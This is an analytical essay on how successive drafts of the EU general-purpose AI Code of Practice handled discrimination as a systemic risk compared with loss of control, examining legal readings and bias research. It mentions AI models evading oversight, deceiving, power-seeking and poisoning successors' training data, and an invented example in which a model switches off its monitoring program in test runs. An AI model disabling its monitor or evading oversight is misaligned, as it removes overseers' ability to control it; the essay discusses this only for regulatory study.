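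Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. Caroli shared some of this concern and warned that a Code written against industry would have no legitimacy. Other participants did heavily outnumber developers, but a provider could also exert influence by sending a large policy team, meeting the chairs in a smaller group and threatening not to sign.

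It is harder to tell how much this access changed the Code. The third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination to the optional category, as Google and Microsoft had asked, and Corporate Europe Observatory treats this as a lobbying success. But the chairs could have made the same change because they read the Act as requiring a systemic risk to come from a model's most advanced capabilities. They agreed not to disclose details of the drafting before July 2030 without the AI Office's permission.

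## How the list of risks changed from draft to draft

The chairs can't explain their choices until 2030, so the best evidence of how they treated discrimination as a risk is the four texts they published between November 2024 and July 2025. Each text lists a few risks that every signatory must assess, plus a wider set that a signatory may or may not identify in its own model.

Where the Code lists a risk matters, even though the Code is voluntary. *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), an analysis by the Dutch responsible-AI organisation ALLAI, describes the Code as the "default and straightforward means" of showing compliance. A provider that relies on it will probably spend most of its effort on the compulsory risks.

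In the table, "compulsory" means every signatory has to assess the risk. "Must consider" means a signatory has to think about this kind of risk but can conclude that it isn't systemic in its own model. "Optional" means the text names the risk only as a suggestion, and "absent" means the text doesn't name the risk.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
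| Cyber offence | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| CBRN | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Compulsory | Compulsory, within loss of human oversight | Compulsory, within loss of control | Compulsory, within loss of control |
| Manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
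| Discrimination | Compulsory if large-scale and illegal | Compulsory if large-scale and illegal | Optional | Must consider |
| Privacy | Optional | Must consider | Optional | Must consider |
| Child sexual abuse material; intimate images made without consent | Absent | Must consider | Optional | Must consider |
| Major accidents; critical infrastructure | Optional | Must consider | Optional | Must consider |
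| Environment | Optional | Must consider | Optional | Must consider |
| Public mental health; concentration of power | Absent | Absent | Absent | Must consider |

In July the duty to consider applies to five broad types of risk, and the last six rows are examples of those types.

### November 2024: a list without a test

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six compulsory risks, each described in a sentence or two. Loss of control meant the "inability to control powerful autonomous general-purpose AI models". Automated AI research, the use of models to develop further models, had its own entry because it could speed up progress unpredictably. The entry on manipulation was very broad and included election interference, loss of trust in the media and even the "oversimplification of knowledge". Signatories could choose to add other risks,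 such as major accidents or mass surveillance.

The chairs published this list before settling how to decide what belonged on it. In a box of open questions, they asked participants which criteria make a risk systemic and which risks to add first. They also asked what to do about AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

### December 2024: longer entries for both concerns

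Five weeks later, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) shortened the list to five entries without dropping any risks. It merged automated AI research with loss of control and renamed the result "loss of human oversight". The entry covered powerful autonomous AI that may threaten public safety because people can't oversee or control it. Its examples included models that evade oversight and models with a tendency to "deceive" (quotation marks in the original).

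The discrimination entry covered "risks from model propensities causing large-scale illegal discrimination". A propensity is a tendency in how a model behaves, whereas a capability is something it can do. Examples were the widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions and a model that passes discriminatory patterns on to many products. A biased model behind hundreds of CV-ranking tools would have fallen under this entry.

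The chairs also excluded lawful free expression and intentional misuse from the entry. It would not cover a landlord who told a model to reject foreign tenants, but it might cover a model that ranked foreign tenants lower without being told to, if enough landlords used the model.

This draft also included the considerations behind the list. Some came from the Act's definition, such as whether a risk is "specific to high-impact capabilities". Others concerned the harm itself, such as how fast it happens and whether anyone can reverse it. The rest were practical, such as whether a model provider can assess the risk at all. Discrimination fits the practical considerations well because researchers have tested models for bias for years, but it fits the one about capabilities less well because the draft itself traced discrimination to propensities. In December, however, the link to capabilities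 was one consideration among many, and the chairs only encouraged providers to use the considerations when looking for further risks.

Even the compulsory entries were provisional. The AI Office thought the list might eventually fit better in its own guidelines, because the definition of systemic risk applies to all top-tier providers, including those that don't sign the Code.

### March 2025: discrimination leaves the compulsory list

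The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) kept four compulsory risks: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which went back to its earlier name. Discrimination moved to an appendix of other risks "for potential consideration". The appendix also listed privacy, free expression, child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, democratic processes and the environment.

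Critics called these risks optional, which is a fair summary but slightly too strong. A provider had to select for assessment any other systemic risk it could reasonably foresee, "provided that" the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. In the December draft, that specificity had been one of many considerations, but now it was a condition. If a new model marked down women's CVs by the same amount as a far weaker model had three years earlier, the provider could argue that the bias had nothing to do with advanced capabilities and leave it unassessed.

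That decision would also have affected outside assessments. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), published a week after the draft, points out that outside assessors only had to examine the risks a provider had identified and didn't have to check whether it had left any out.

The draft also applied different rules to the two groups of risks for deciding how much risk is too much. In December a provider had to define risk tiers, including an unacceptable one, for every systemic risk it identified. In March this duty remained only for the four compulsory risks. The chairs' example of an unacceptable tier for loss of control was a model that sabotages later models by poisoning their training data. Their example for cyber offence was a model that can fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at no more than the cost of human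 experts. They gave no example for discrimination, and a provider that did assess it no longer had to define tiers for it in advance.

Manipulation stayed on the compulsory list, but its meaning narrowed. The December entry had mentioned democratic values and large-scale election interference. The March entry dropped the mention of elections and covered distorting people's decisions, particularly over long conversations, in ways likely to cause significant harm on a large scale. It still covered some harm to rights, because it mentioned fraud and the exploitation of people based on protected characteristics, such as ethnicity or disability.

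### The reasons the drafters gave

The chairs wrote in a note on changes that they had sharpened the list to focus on risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. They added that some of the removed risks were serious but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They named the Act's rules for AI systems, the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

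The first reason is about what the law means and the second is about who should do the work. They can both be true, but the second depends on whether the other laws deal with the problem. CDT argued that they leave gaps. For example, the maker of a high-risk CV-ranking tool only has to manage risks that it can reasonably reduce through its own design or by giving adequate technical information, which may exclude bias in somebody else's model. The Digital Services Act's systemic-risk duties apply only to very large platforms. That argument has been weaker for OpenAI since the Commission designated ChatGPT in August 2026, but it still holds for companies that only supply models to other businesses.

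Some problems are also easier to find at the source. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) mentions LAION-5B, a large collection of images for training AI. Researchers were able to find child sexual abuse material in it only because the collection was public. Most companies keep their training data private, so outsiders often cannot check it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, compared AI models to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards instead of certifying every car model that uses the same engine.

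The chairs also applied the second reason unevenly. Manipulation stayed on the compulsory list even though the AI Act already bans AI systems that use certain manipulative techniques. The March entry on manipulation even referred to the Commission's guidelines on that ban. This suggests the first reason, about capabilities, mattered more to them, since a better model may well be more persuasive.

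The chairs gave another explanation on their website. According to the joint letter from civil society, published by CDT, they wanted to "make the AI Act compliance as easy as possible" with a framework that "many companies are already using". The signatories replied that only one of the company safety policies cited on the website made a serious attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material. A Code that followed company practice would therefore repeat its omissions. The chairs had a practical reason to make compliance easy, because a voluntary code needs companies to sign it. That explains why the list suited the companies, but it doesn't show that the list was complete.

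Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that, at a civil society workshop on 24 March, someone also spoke of the need to reduce the requirements on AI companies so that Europe wouldn't miss out on innovation. The workshop's rules prevented Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues from naming the speaker, so the remark can't be attributed to the chairs.

It is unclear from the chairs' notes how much Google's and Microsoft's requests mattered. The chairs had received 336 written submissions on the December draft, and they credited such feedback for some changes, including the return to the old name for loss of control and the looser rule on risk tiers. They didn't mention feedback when they explained why they removed risks from the compulsory list.

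### Two letters to the Commission

Industry groups had mixed reactions to the revised draft. Kroet's *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code* quotes the technology lobby CCIA, which said that "serious issues remain", including copyright, trade secrets and outside risk assessments. DOT Europe, which represents internet companies, found the text "somewhat improved". The article quotes neither group on discrimination. Hugging Face welcomed the plan for regular updates but repeated its objections to the compulsory risks, which it had found too speculative from the start.

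The strongest protest came from people who had negotiated the AI Act. Their letter to Henna Virkkunen became public on 25 March 2025. The signatories were Carme Artigas, who had led the talks for the Spanish presidency of the Council, and seven current and former members of the European Parliament. The seven came from four political groups, ranging from the centre-right to the Greens, and included Brando Benifei, Axel Voss, Svenja Hahn and Kim van Sparrentak.

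They wrote that the negotiators had never intended to make the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. In their view the chairs had confused the test for putting a model in the top tier with the risks its provider must then assess. They also cited the 2012 ruling on sea-border patrols and argued that a code of practice can't narrow what the legislature has agreed. They asked Virkkunen to secure a Code that protects health, safety, rights and democracy, and to reject any that does not.

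The letter was an unusual intervention, and Artigas's signature made it harder to dismiss as Parliament trying to reopen an issue it had lost. But the Spanish presidency's drafts of October and November 2023 had not named fundamental rights as part of systemic risk. If the Council side shared the intention described in the letter, it probably adopted it only in the last days of the talks.

The joint civil society letter followed within three days. It is undated, but it cites the negotiators' letter, and Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues mention it in their article of 28 March. Sixteen organisations and individuals signed it, including Avaaz, the European Writers' Council, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, and the children's rights, free-expression and AI governance groups that had been active in the drafting.

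The signatories also wrote to Virkkunen, but their request was more specific than the negotiators'. They wanted the compulsory list to include rights and child-protection risks, and warned that companies building on a model would otherwise have to find its problems themselves. They also worried that the Code's list could influence the technical standards meant to replace the Code.

Both letters arrived before 30 March, the deadline for written comments given in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The chairs therefore had time to respond, and the delay to July gave them more time than they had expected.

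### What the July 2025 text restored

The final safety chapter, which the European Commission (2025) published on 10 July, has the same four compulsory risks as the March draft. The main change is that a provider must now list other risks that could come from its model, based on five types, one for each interest named in the Act's definition. In the March draft, it only had to consider such risks "as appropriate". The chapter's examples include non-discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

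The final text also added two examples that no draft had named: public mental health and the concentration of power. Concentration of power is a concern in both traditions. The entry on manipulation again mentions democratic processes and fundamental rights, which partly reverses the narrowing in March.

Discrimination did not return to the compulsory list. A provider has to consider risks to fundamental rights, but it can still decide that a particular bias isn't specific to its model's high-impact capabilities and therefore isn't systemic. A company whose new model is exactly as biased as an old one could reach the same conclusion under the July version as under the March one, although it would have to consider the question first. This was less than the negotiators and the civil society groups had asked for.

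Benifei accepted the result anyway. Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reports that he and Michael McNamara, who co-chaired Parliament's working group on AI, welcomed the Code as a "compromise" and a necessary first layer of protection, but worried about its implementation. In March, Benifei had been willing to see the Commission reject a weak Code. But by July, rejection would have left providers without a code just as their duties began, and it was still unclear whether the large companies would sign.

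People who worked on the most advanced models were generally more positive. CSET, a technology and security research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices" and could improve safety if enough companies adopted it. Among AI safety organisations, SaferAI was pleased with the result and The Future Society was less pleased.

### Why the text changed again

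Unlike the second and third drafts, the final chapter has no notes explaining its changes. The letters may have made a difference, because the chairs moved towards the critics' position after receiving them. But the chairs also had more than 100 written responses from the working group on risk assessment, as well as legal advice from the AI Office. Even without the letters, someone could have pointed out that the Act's definition includes fundamental rights and that a code treating them as optional might not pass the Commission's review.

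It is also not known when the chairs made the change. In the open letter of 25 June, Geoffrey Hinton and other signatories still complained that assessing risks to fundamental rights was optional. They may not have known about the new wording, or they may have known and found it too weak.

In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs responsible for the safety chapter still described the link to frontier capabilities as the "core component" of the Act's definition, and asked the Commission to state publicly that the obligations apply only to risks specific to the frontier. They also mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" without saying what these were. It therefore seems likely that the July wording was a concession on what providers have to consider, made by people who still thought most discrimination would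 not meet the definition.

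## Whether a systemic risk must come from frontier capabilities

The July text left each provider to decide whether a bias in its model is systemic. The answer depends mainly on what "specific to" means in Article 3(65), which requires a systemic risk to be specific to the high-impact capabilities of GPAI models. On the narrow reading, a risk is systemic only if it arises from capabilities at the frontier. On the broad reading, it can also be systemic because people use an advanced model at great scale. No EU court has interpreted the phrase yet.

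### The narrow reading

The argument for leaving most discrimination out of the category is short:

1. A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities.
2. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.
3. Older and weaker models also discriminate.
4. Discrimination is therefore usually not a systemic risk.

The first two steps follow the Act almost word for word, and nobody disputes the third. But the conclusion follows only if "specific to" rules out risks that weaker models also pose. Even then, some threats to rights would count as systemic risks. For example, if a new model could identify the author of an anonymous complaint from its writing style, and no earlier model could, that threat to privacy would depend on a frontier capability.

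The chairs of the safety chapter held a version of this view. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they wrote that they had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They worried that the computing threshold would cover hundreds of models within a few years, and asked the Commission to raise it, let providers contest it quickly, or consider thresholds based on capabilities. They had a good practical reason, since rules written for the companies with the largest safety teams would heavily burden a small company whose model is two years behind.

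However, how many providers have duties and which risks they must assess are separate questions. The Commission could limit the duties to ten companies and still require all ten to assess discrimination. The chairs wanted to limit both the providers and the risks, and the final Code limits the risks. It treats a link to high-impact capabilities as an "essential" characteristic of a systemic risk, while reach is only a "contributing" one, along with features such as speed and irreversibility. A harm that reaches 100 million people but lacks that link is therefore not a systemic risk under the Code.

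### The broad reading

In its paper on the March 2025 draft, CDT objected that this approach tests for frontier capabilities twice. A model first has to be advanced enough for the top tier, and then each of its risks has to come from the capabilities that make it advanced. CDT thought the first test should be enough, because companies will build many products on a top-tier model and so spread its faults, including old ones, much further than before.

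Several parts of the Act support this. The definition mentions reach, Annex XIII counts business users and end users, and Recital 110 names bias and privacy and describes systemic risks as growing with both capabilities and reach. CDT also pointed to two less obvious provisions. Providers of top-tier models must report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Under Article 41, the Commission may write its own specifications if technical standards, including those for GPAI models, don't sufficiently address fundamental rights. CDT found it strange that neglecting rights could disqualify a standard but not a code of practice.

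The mention of reach is weak evidence, because a risk with great reach must still be specific to high-impact capabilities. The argument from incident reports is also weak, because a single death counts as a serious incident, but nobody thinks every risk of a single death is systemic. Annex XIII is better evidence, since designating a weak model because it has many users would make little sense if only frontier risks counted. Article 41 suggests that lawmakers expected the rules for GPAI models to address risks to rights, though it doesn't specify which ones.

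In their letter to Henna Virkkunen, the AI Act's negotiators compared it with the Digital Services Act, under which a platform that passes the user threshold has to assess every kind of risk on the list, whatever the reason for its size. They argued that, similarly, a model enters the AI Act's top tier because of its capabilities or reach, and its provider then has to assess all its risks to health, safety, security, rights and society. They saw no need for a further test of how significant each risk is. They also relied on Article 1, which lists the protection of fundamental rights among the AI Act's purposes.

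The weakness of this argument is that the words "specific to" appear in the definition of the risk, not in the rules for classifying models. The letter quotes other parts of the definition but doesn't address those words, which have no equivalent in the Digital Services Act. The negotiators' account of their intentions would also carry limited weight in court, because EU judges look mainly at a law's wording, context and purpose, and much less at what individual negotiators say afterwards.

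### Three meanings of "specific to"

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards, 2025) examines the phrase more closely than either side did in the dispute over the Code. A 2026 revision distinguishes three meanings.

The first reading requires that a whole category of risk, such as cyberattacks or discrimination, exist only in the most advanced models. This would exclude almost every risk, because older models can also help write a phishing email or find basic information about dangerous chemicals. If discrimination fails this test, most of the Code's four compulsory risks fail it too.

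On the second reading, the category of risk can be old, but the level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models. For example, an old model might give someone planning a biological attack roughly the information in a textbook, while a new one helps with the steps where attackers usually fail. That difference would make the risk of biological attack systemic.

On the third reading, the risk only has to come from capabilities that advanced models have, even if weaker models have them too. Writing text would count as such a capability, and most discrimination and most false statements by chatbots would count as such risks.

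Hacker and colleagues would prefer a definition as open as the third meaning, but they conclude that the second prevails. Article 3 defines risk by probability and severity, which are matters of degree, and Recital 110 describes risks that increase with capabilities. The third meaning is hard to reconcile with Article 51, which ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and computation, because these would be odd ways to identify an ability as ordinary as writing text.

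The second meaning is probably the best reading of the Act. It lets the words "specific to" limit the category without excluding biological weapons, and it fits the Code's description of weapons risk, which includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry". It also means that discrimination by older models doesn't prove that discrimination can't be a systemic risk. A new model's bias can qualify if it is much greater than that of older models in some respect and the increase comes from the new model's better capabilities. Bias that is the same or smaller probably doesn't qualify, however unfair it is, so whether discrimination belongs in the category depends partly on measurements of bias in new and older models.

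### Whether bias grows with capability

CDT argued that some discrimination does come from high-impact capabilities, citing a March 2024 study by Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. The researchers tested how language models judge speakers of African American English when no one's race is mentioned. They adapted a linguistics experiment in which listeners hear the same message in two dialects and rate the speakers.

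One set of texts paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with versions in standard American English. For example, "they be feelin too real" became "they feel too real". The researchers put each version into a sentence such as "A person who says [tweet] tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with words like "lazy" or "intelligent". Since both versions meant the same thing, any difference in those likelihoods had to come from the dialect.

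They tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The models associated the dialect with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs. In invented trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of the dialect speakers and 62.1% of the others. When the researchers stated people's race instead, most models described them much more positively.

The most important finding for the definition is that larger models understood the dialect better and showed less open prejudice against African Americans, but more hidden prejudice against speakers of the dialect. A plausible explanation is that a model has to recognise a dialect before it can apply a stereotype to its speakers. If so, the bias would depend on a capability, as CDT claimed.

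But the evidence on size was limited. Most of the models dated from around 2019, and only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could have belonged to the largest of the four size groups. Those two were also trained differently from the others, so size may not have been the only cause.

Later research on German gives better evidence. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) used 350 Wikipedia texts in seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German, with versions in standard German. It asked ten models to choose between a dialect writer and a standard German writer, for example which one to send to a job stall for psychiatrists and which to one for farmworkers. On choices about education, GPT-5 Mini followed the stereotype of dialect speakers about 95% of the time.

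Bui and colleagues also compared a smaller and a larger model from each of four families, on six stereotypes. When the models made decisions from the texts alone, the larger model was significantly more biased in 22 of the 24 comparisons, and the other two showed no significant difference. This result is also more relevant to EU law than that of the American study, because the Charter prohibits discrimination on grounds that include language and social origin.

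Even so, the larger models in these comparisons were not necessarily at the frontier. One comparison used the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version on about 15 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb takes around 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Both models therefore fall below the threshold for the top tier.

Other kinds of bias follow different patterns. *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* (2025) compared the same two Llama models on puzzles that encourage reliance on stereotypes. It found that the larger model was less biased in small puzzles, but neither was consistently better in large ones.

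Reasoning step by step before answering may make some companies' models less biased. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found large reductions in bias in GPT and Claude models, but small and statistically insignificant ones in Gemini and Llama. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models with indirect clues, such as describing someone as praying five times a day instead of as Muslim. In open-weight models, which anyone can download, bias was more than six times higher with indirect clues than with explicit labels, and asking the models to reason step by step left most of this gap.

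Dialect bias has persisted. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and C., 2026) found that it gets worse when a model compares two people directly, as a tool that ranks job applicants might. Additional training reduced the bias for some traits when the model judged one text at a time, but less reliably in direct comparisons. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, September 2026) reported bias against African American English and Nigerian Pidgin across ten open-weight models that judged possible tenants and neighbours. The effects were small, and only modestly larger than those from trivial differences such as liking red or blue. The study didn't test whether bias grew with model size.

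Hidden dialect bias has apparently grown with capability in several model families, but this is not true of discrimination generally. None of these studies tested the most advanced models of late 2026. A provider that wants to exclude dialect bias from its assessment should have to test for it first, because the published evidence gives no good reason to assume that the risk is unchanged.

### What to compare with what

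Hacker and colleagues also find the evidence on model size and bias mixed, but still conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk under the AI Act. They further argue that people use the most advanced models for more purposes and trust them more, so the same bias does more damage. This argument relies partly on a model's reach to meet the condition about capabilities.

Suppose an old model screens 1 million job applications from women each year and wrongly rejects 2% of them, or 20,000. Its successor is so much better at reading CVs that employers use it for 10 million applications from women, and it wrongly rejects 1% of them, or 100,000. The harm is five times as large even though the bias has halved, so a provider could report that the risk has fallen while a rights organisation reports that it has risen.

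The organisation has a reasonable case if employers adopted the new model because of its frontier capabilities, since those capabilities then indirectly caused the extra harm. The case is much weaker if they adopted it because it was cheap or came free with their office software. The Act does not explain whether "specific to" covers such indirect effects, and this may be the most important question about discrimination that a court would have to settle.

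The choice of older model matters too. Hacker and colleagues want "most advanced" to refer to a fairly fixed level of capability, such as that of the best models in August 2024, so that a provider keeps its duties when a competitor releases a better model. They add that if the standard moved with every release, the computing threshold would be almost pointless, because a provider could escape it as soon as its model fell behind. But the Commission rejects a fixed level in its guidelines, so a bias could stop counting as a systemic risk once cheaper models had it too.

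Safeguards raise a similar problem. Discussing cyberattacks, Hacker and colleagues argue that a provider must judge the risk of a model without its safeguards, because otherwise the Act would stop applying to a model once it had the safeguards that the Act requires. Consistency would require the same for bias, so a company that had trained its model not to stereotype people couldn't use the good results to show that there was never a risk to assess. But developers use much of the same training to make a model useful, so it is often unclear what the model "without safeguards" would be.

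### Whether other laws already cover the harm

The chairs' second reason for moving risks to fundamental rights off the compulsory list was that other laws deal with them better. CDT answered this argument by going through those laws one by one.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems don't cover every product in which a biased model could do harm. A general chatbot that gives worse career advice to people who write in dialect is not a recruitment tool, so probably only disclosure duties apply to it. When a product is high-risk, only public bodies and some private companies must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The Act also requires checks for bias in training data, but CDT argued that this duty applies to the provider of the underlying model only if that provider also counts as the provider of the high-risk system.

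The GDPR protects personal data, and model providers may have to comply with it, but it was still unclear how. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, issued an opinion under which regulators decide case by case whether a model contains personal data. CDT thought the Code should have turned the opinion's suggestions into common practice.

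The Digital Services Act covers developers only if they also run a very large platform or search engine, and the Digital Markets Act doesn't require gatekeepers to assess risks to fundamental rights at all.

CDT's reply is convincing about the gaps, but it understates what toolmakers can do. The maker of a CV-ranking tool can test the finished product and switch to another model if the results are bad. That works only if the toolmaker runs the right tests and another supplier's model is better. It could easily fail for dialect bias, which Bui and colleagues found in every model they tested.

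The existence of other laws can't settle what Article 3(65) means. Criminal law already prohibits hacking and building biological weapons, but the Code still requires providers to assess the risks of both. The Act includes a presumption for very large platforms that comply with the Digital Services Act, but no similar one for compliance with the GDPR or the high-risk rules, so lawmakers probably didn't intend either to replace a provider's assessment of systemic risk.

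### An account without the frontier

Hacker and colleagues think the AI Act's definition is a mistake and offer their own. They compared about 20 definitions from finance, climate policy and other fields, and identified four features: the scale of the damage, harm to society beyond the sum of individual losses, irreversibility, and complexity or connections that let a failure spread. None of these features concerns how advanced a model is.

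They also distinguish four levels at which AI can create systemic risk:

- One widely used model fails.
- Several models fail in the same way at the same time.
- A model and a large platform reinforce each other, for example when a recommender spreads biased AI output to millions of people.
- Public authorities, banks or similar institutions come to depend on a model.

The second level is the hardest for the AI Act to deal with. If every leading model marks down the same applicants, a person rejected by one employer may have little chance with the rest. Yet each provider could truthfully report that its own model is no worse than the others.

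The September 2025 version of the paper tests five examples against the two laws and this framework. All five count as systemic risks under the framework, and the table shows the results under the two laws.

| Example | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Yes, as a threat to public security | Yes |
| Large-scale discrimination | Yes, explicitly | Yes, despite mixed evidence on model size |
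| False statements by AI | Yes, if a very large platform or search engine uses the AI | Arguably not, because better models make fewer |
| Cybersecurity | Yes, through its effects on security and rights | Yes for attacks; unclear for weaknesses in the model itself |
| Environmental damage | Yes, through health and rights | Yes, because advanced models use far more energy and water |

Hacker and colleagues prefer the platform law largely because of the difference in the third row. A chatbot that invents facts less often than its predecessor, but sounds more convincing and has many more users, could do greater damage to public debate. Under the Digital Services Act, the company's duty to assess that risk doesn't depend on whether the chatbot improves on older models. The 2026 revision leaves slightly more room for the AI Act to cover false statements, because people may be more likely to act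 on a well-written falsehood. Hacker and colleagues also prefer the platform law because it doesn't require an effect on the Union market.

Their framework has the opposite weakness from the AI Act's definition. It accepts all five examples, so the test shows little about the category's limits. They exclude isolated cases, such as ChatGPT falsely linking a Norwegian man to the murder of children, but many harms lie between one false accusation and the breakdown of public debate. A regulator with a few dozen specialists would still have to choose among those harms.

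Their most useful proposal is to define systemic risk separately from deciding which companies have to manage it. The law could recognise that an older or weaker model can cause systemic harm, and still spare small companies by imposing duties only above a certain size or level of capability. One of their examples is non-frontier image models that turn ordinary photographs of women into fake nudes. Lawmakers could decide that regulating every such model would cost too much, but they would have to defend that as an enforcement choice, because the definition would no longer imply that the harm isn't systemic.

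## How the final Code treats a loss-of-control risk and a discrimination risk

A provider that has signed the Code can't wait for a court to interpret "specific to", because before each release it has to decide which systemic risks its model poses and whether they are low enough to accept. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out ten commitments for this, each divided into numbered measures. The first is to write a Framework, a general document that explains how the provider manages systemic risk. The provider then applies the Framework to each model.

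Norda, an invented company, is about to release a model that can do software work on its own for days. Six times in 2,000 test runs, the model switched off the program monitoring it, apparently because the program slowed it down. Norda's previous model never did this.

Norda's models also run inside recruitment tools from 350 other companies. Testers gave the new model pairs of German-language job applications with the same content. One application in each pair used phrasing typical of native German speakers, and the other used equally correct phrasing typical of native Turkish speakers. The new model shortlisted 46% of the first group and 40% of the second. The previous model, which was worse at detecting style, shortlisted 45% and 43%.

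The chapter treats loss of control and discrimination differently both when Norda identifies its risks and when it sets the criteria for accepting them.

### Identifying the two risks

Under Measure 2.1(2), Norda has to include the four systemic risks specified in Appendix 1.4, which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes as a "mandatory floor". Loss of control is one of them, so Norda would have to assess it even if the model had never touched the monitoring program. Norda could conclude that the risk is very low, but only after a full analysis.

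Discrimination has to qualify as a systemic risk through the process in Measure 2.1(1). Norda first lists risks that might be systemic, based on the five types in Appendix 1.1. It can hardly omit discrimination, because non-discrimination is one of the examples it must draw upon. It also has to consider past incidents and relevant public information from the AI Office. A European Commission Q&A from December 2024 gave "harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale" as an example of systemic risk. Norda then examines the nature and sources of each listed risk and decides which ones are systemic.

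Norda's bias seems to meet the Act's conditions, which Appendix 1.2 repeats as essential characteristics. The gap between the groups has grown from two percentage points to six because the new model is better at noticing style. The bias affects hiring across the EU and spreads through 350 tools. It has several of the six contributing characteristics: it grows with capability and reach, an update could carry it into every tool overnight, and applicants can't get back the jobs they missed. The appendix doesn't specify how many contributing characteristics a risk needs, if any.

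Suppose the gap had stayed at two points. Norda could argue that the bias isn't specific to high-impact capabilities and remove it from the list. If the tools handle 2 million applications a year from the second group, the model would still wrongly exclude up to 40,000 of them from shortlists. But Norda would then not need a scenario, estimate, outside test or acceptance criterion for discrimination. This is the main point at which a provider can drop a rights risk, and a provider can't drop loss of control in the same way.

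The order of the steps makes it easier for a provider to drop discrimination. The chapter requires thorough model evaluations for risks that a provider has already identified, and it doesn't specify which bias tests to run before then. If Norda's testers had only swapped men's and women's names and found no increase in bias, they would have missed the effect of phrasing, and Norda could have dropped discrimination in good faith.

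Other parts of the chapter make it harder to drop a risk carelessly. Under the recital on precaution, providers should take current adoption rates into account, so Norda should also count the recruitment tools it expects next year. It has to describe its identification process to the AI Office and keep track of key decisions in case the Office asks. But the chapter doesn't explicitly require a reason for each rejected risk. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, is stricter, because its imaginary developer promises to explain why it included or excluded specific risks.

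Dropping the discrimination risk under the Code also doesn't guarantee that Norda has complied with the Act. In the text of Article 55 reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, following a code only helps a provider demonstrate compliance, while a "presumption of conformity" comes from following harmonised standards. CSET nevertheless describes the Code as offering that presumption. Under the chapter's objectives, following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Commission could therefore accept that Norda followed the Code's steps and still find that it had missed a systemic risk.

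### Bias and power-seeking in the same lists

The two traditions are closest in Appendix 1.3, which lists possible sources of systemic risk. Its 14 capabilities include evading human oversight, self-replication and capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". Its ten propensities include discriminatory bias, "power-seeking" (in quotation marks in the original) and a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, such as for deception. The appendix lists misalignment with human intent and misalignment with human values separately, and gives disregard for fundamental rights as the example of the latter.

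Appendix 1.4 uses the same idea in its entry on loss of control, which may emerge from misalignment with "human intent or values". This wording gives only weak support for treating Norda's bias as a form of loss of control, and therefore as compulsory to assess, because Norda can still retrain or withdraw a model that ranks people unfairly. The argument would be stronger if repeated retraining had failed to remove the bias, but by that reasoning every persistent defect would count, including a tendency to invent facts.

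The entry also mentions deception, self-improvement, resistance to goal changes and models that build other models. It is broad in scale too, with no minimum for how long control is lost or how much harm follows, whereas the cyber offence entry covers only "large-scale sophisticated" attacks. A customer who can't stop Norda's model for an afternoon has literally lost control of it. But in cases of doubt, the chapter refers back to the Act's definition of systemic risk, so the incident would probably matter mainly as a warning of something worse.

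Harmful manipulation is the only specified risk whose description mentions fundamental rights. It covers the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, including "exploitation based on protected characteristics". A chatbot that talked thousands of elderly people into bad loans would fit. Norda's hiring bias would not, because there is no sign that the model or anyone else intends the distorted picture of applicants it gives recruiters. Hacker and colleagues call the final text a compromise and note that the specified risks otherwise hardly mention fundamental rights.

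### Scenarios, tests and estimates

If Norda keeps discrimination on the list, it must put both risks through the same analysis, though it may go into less detail on a smaller risk.

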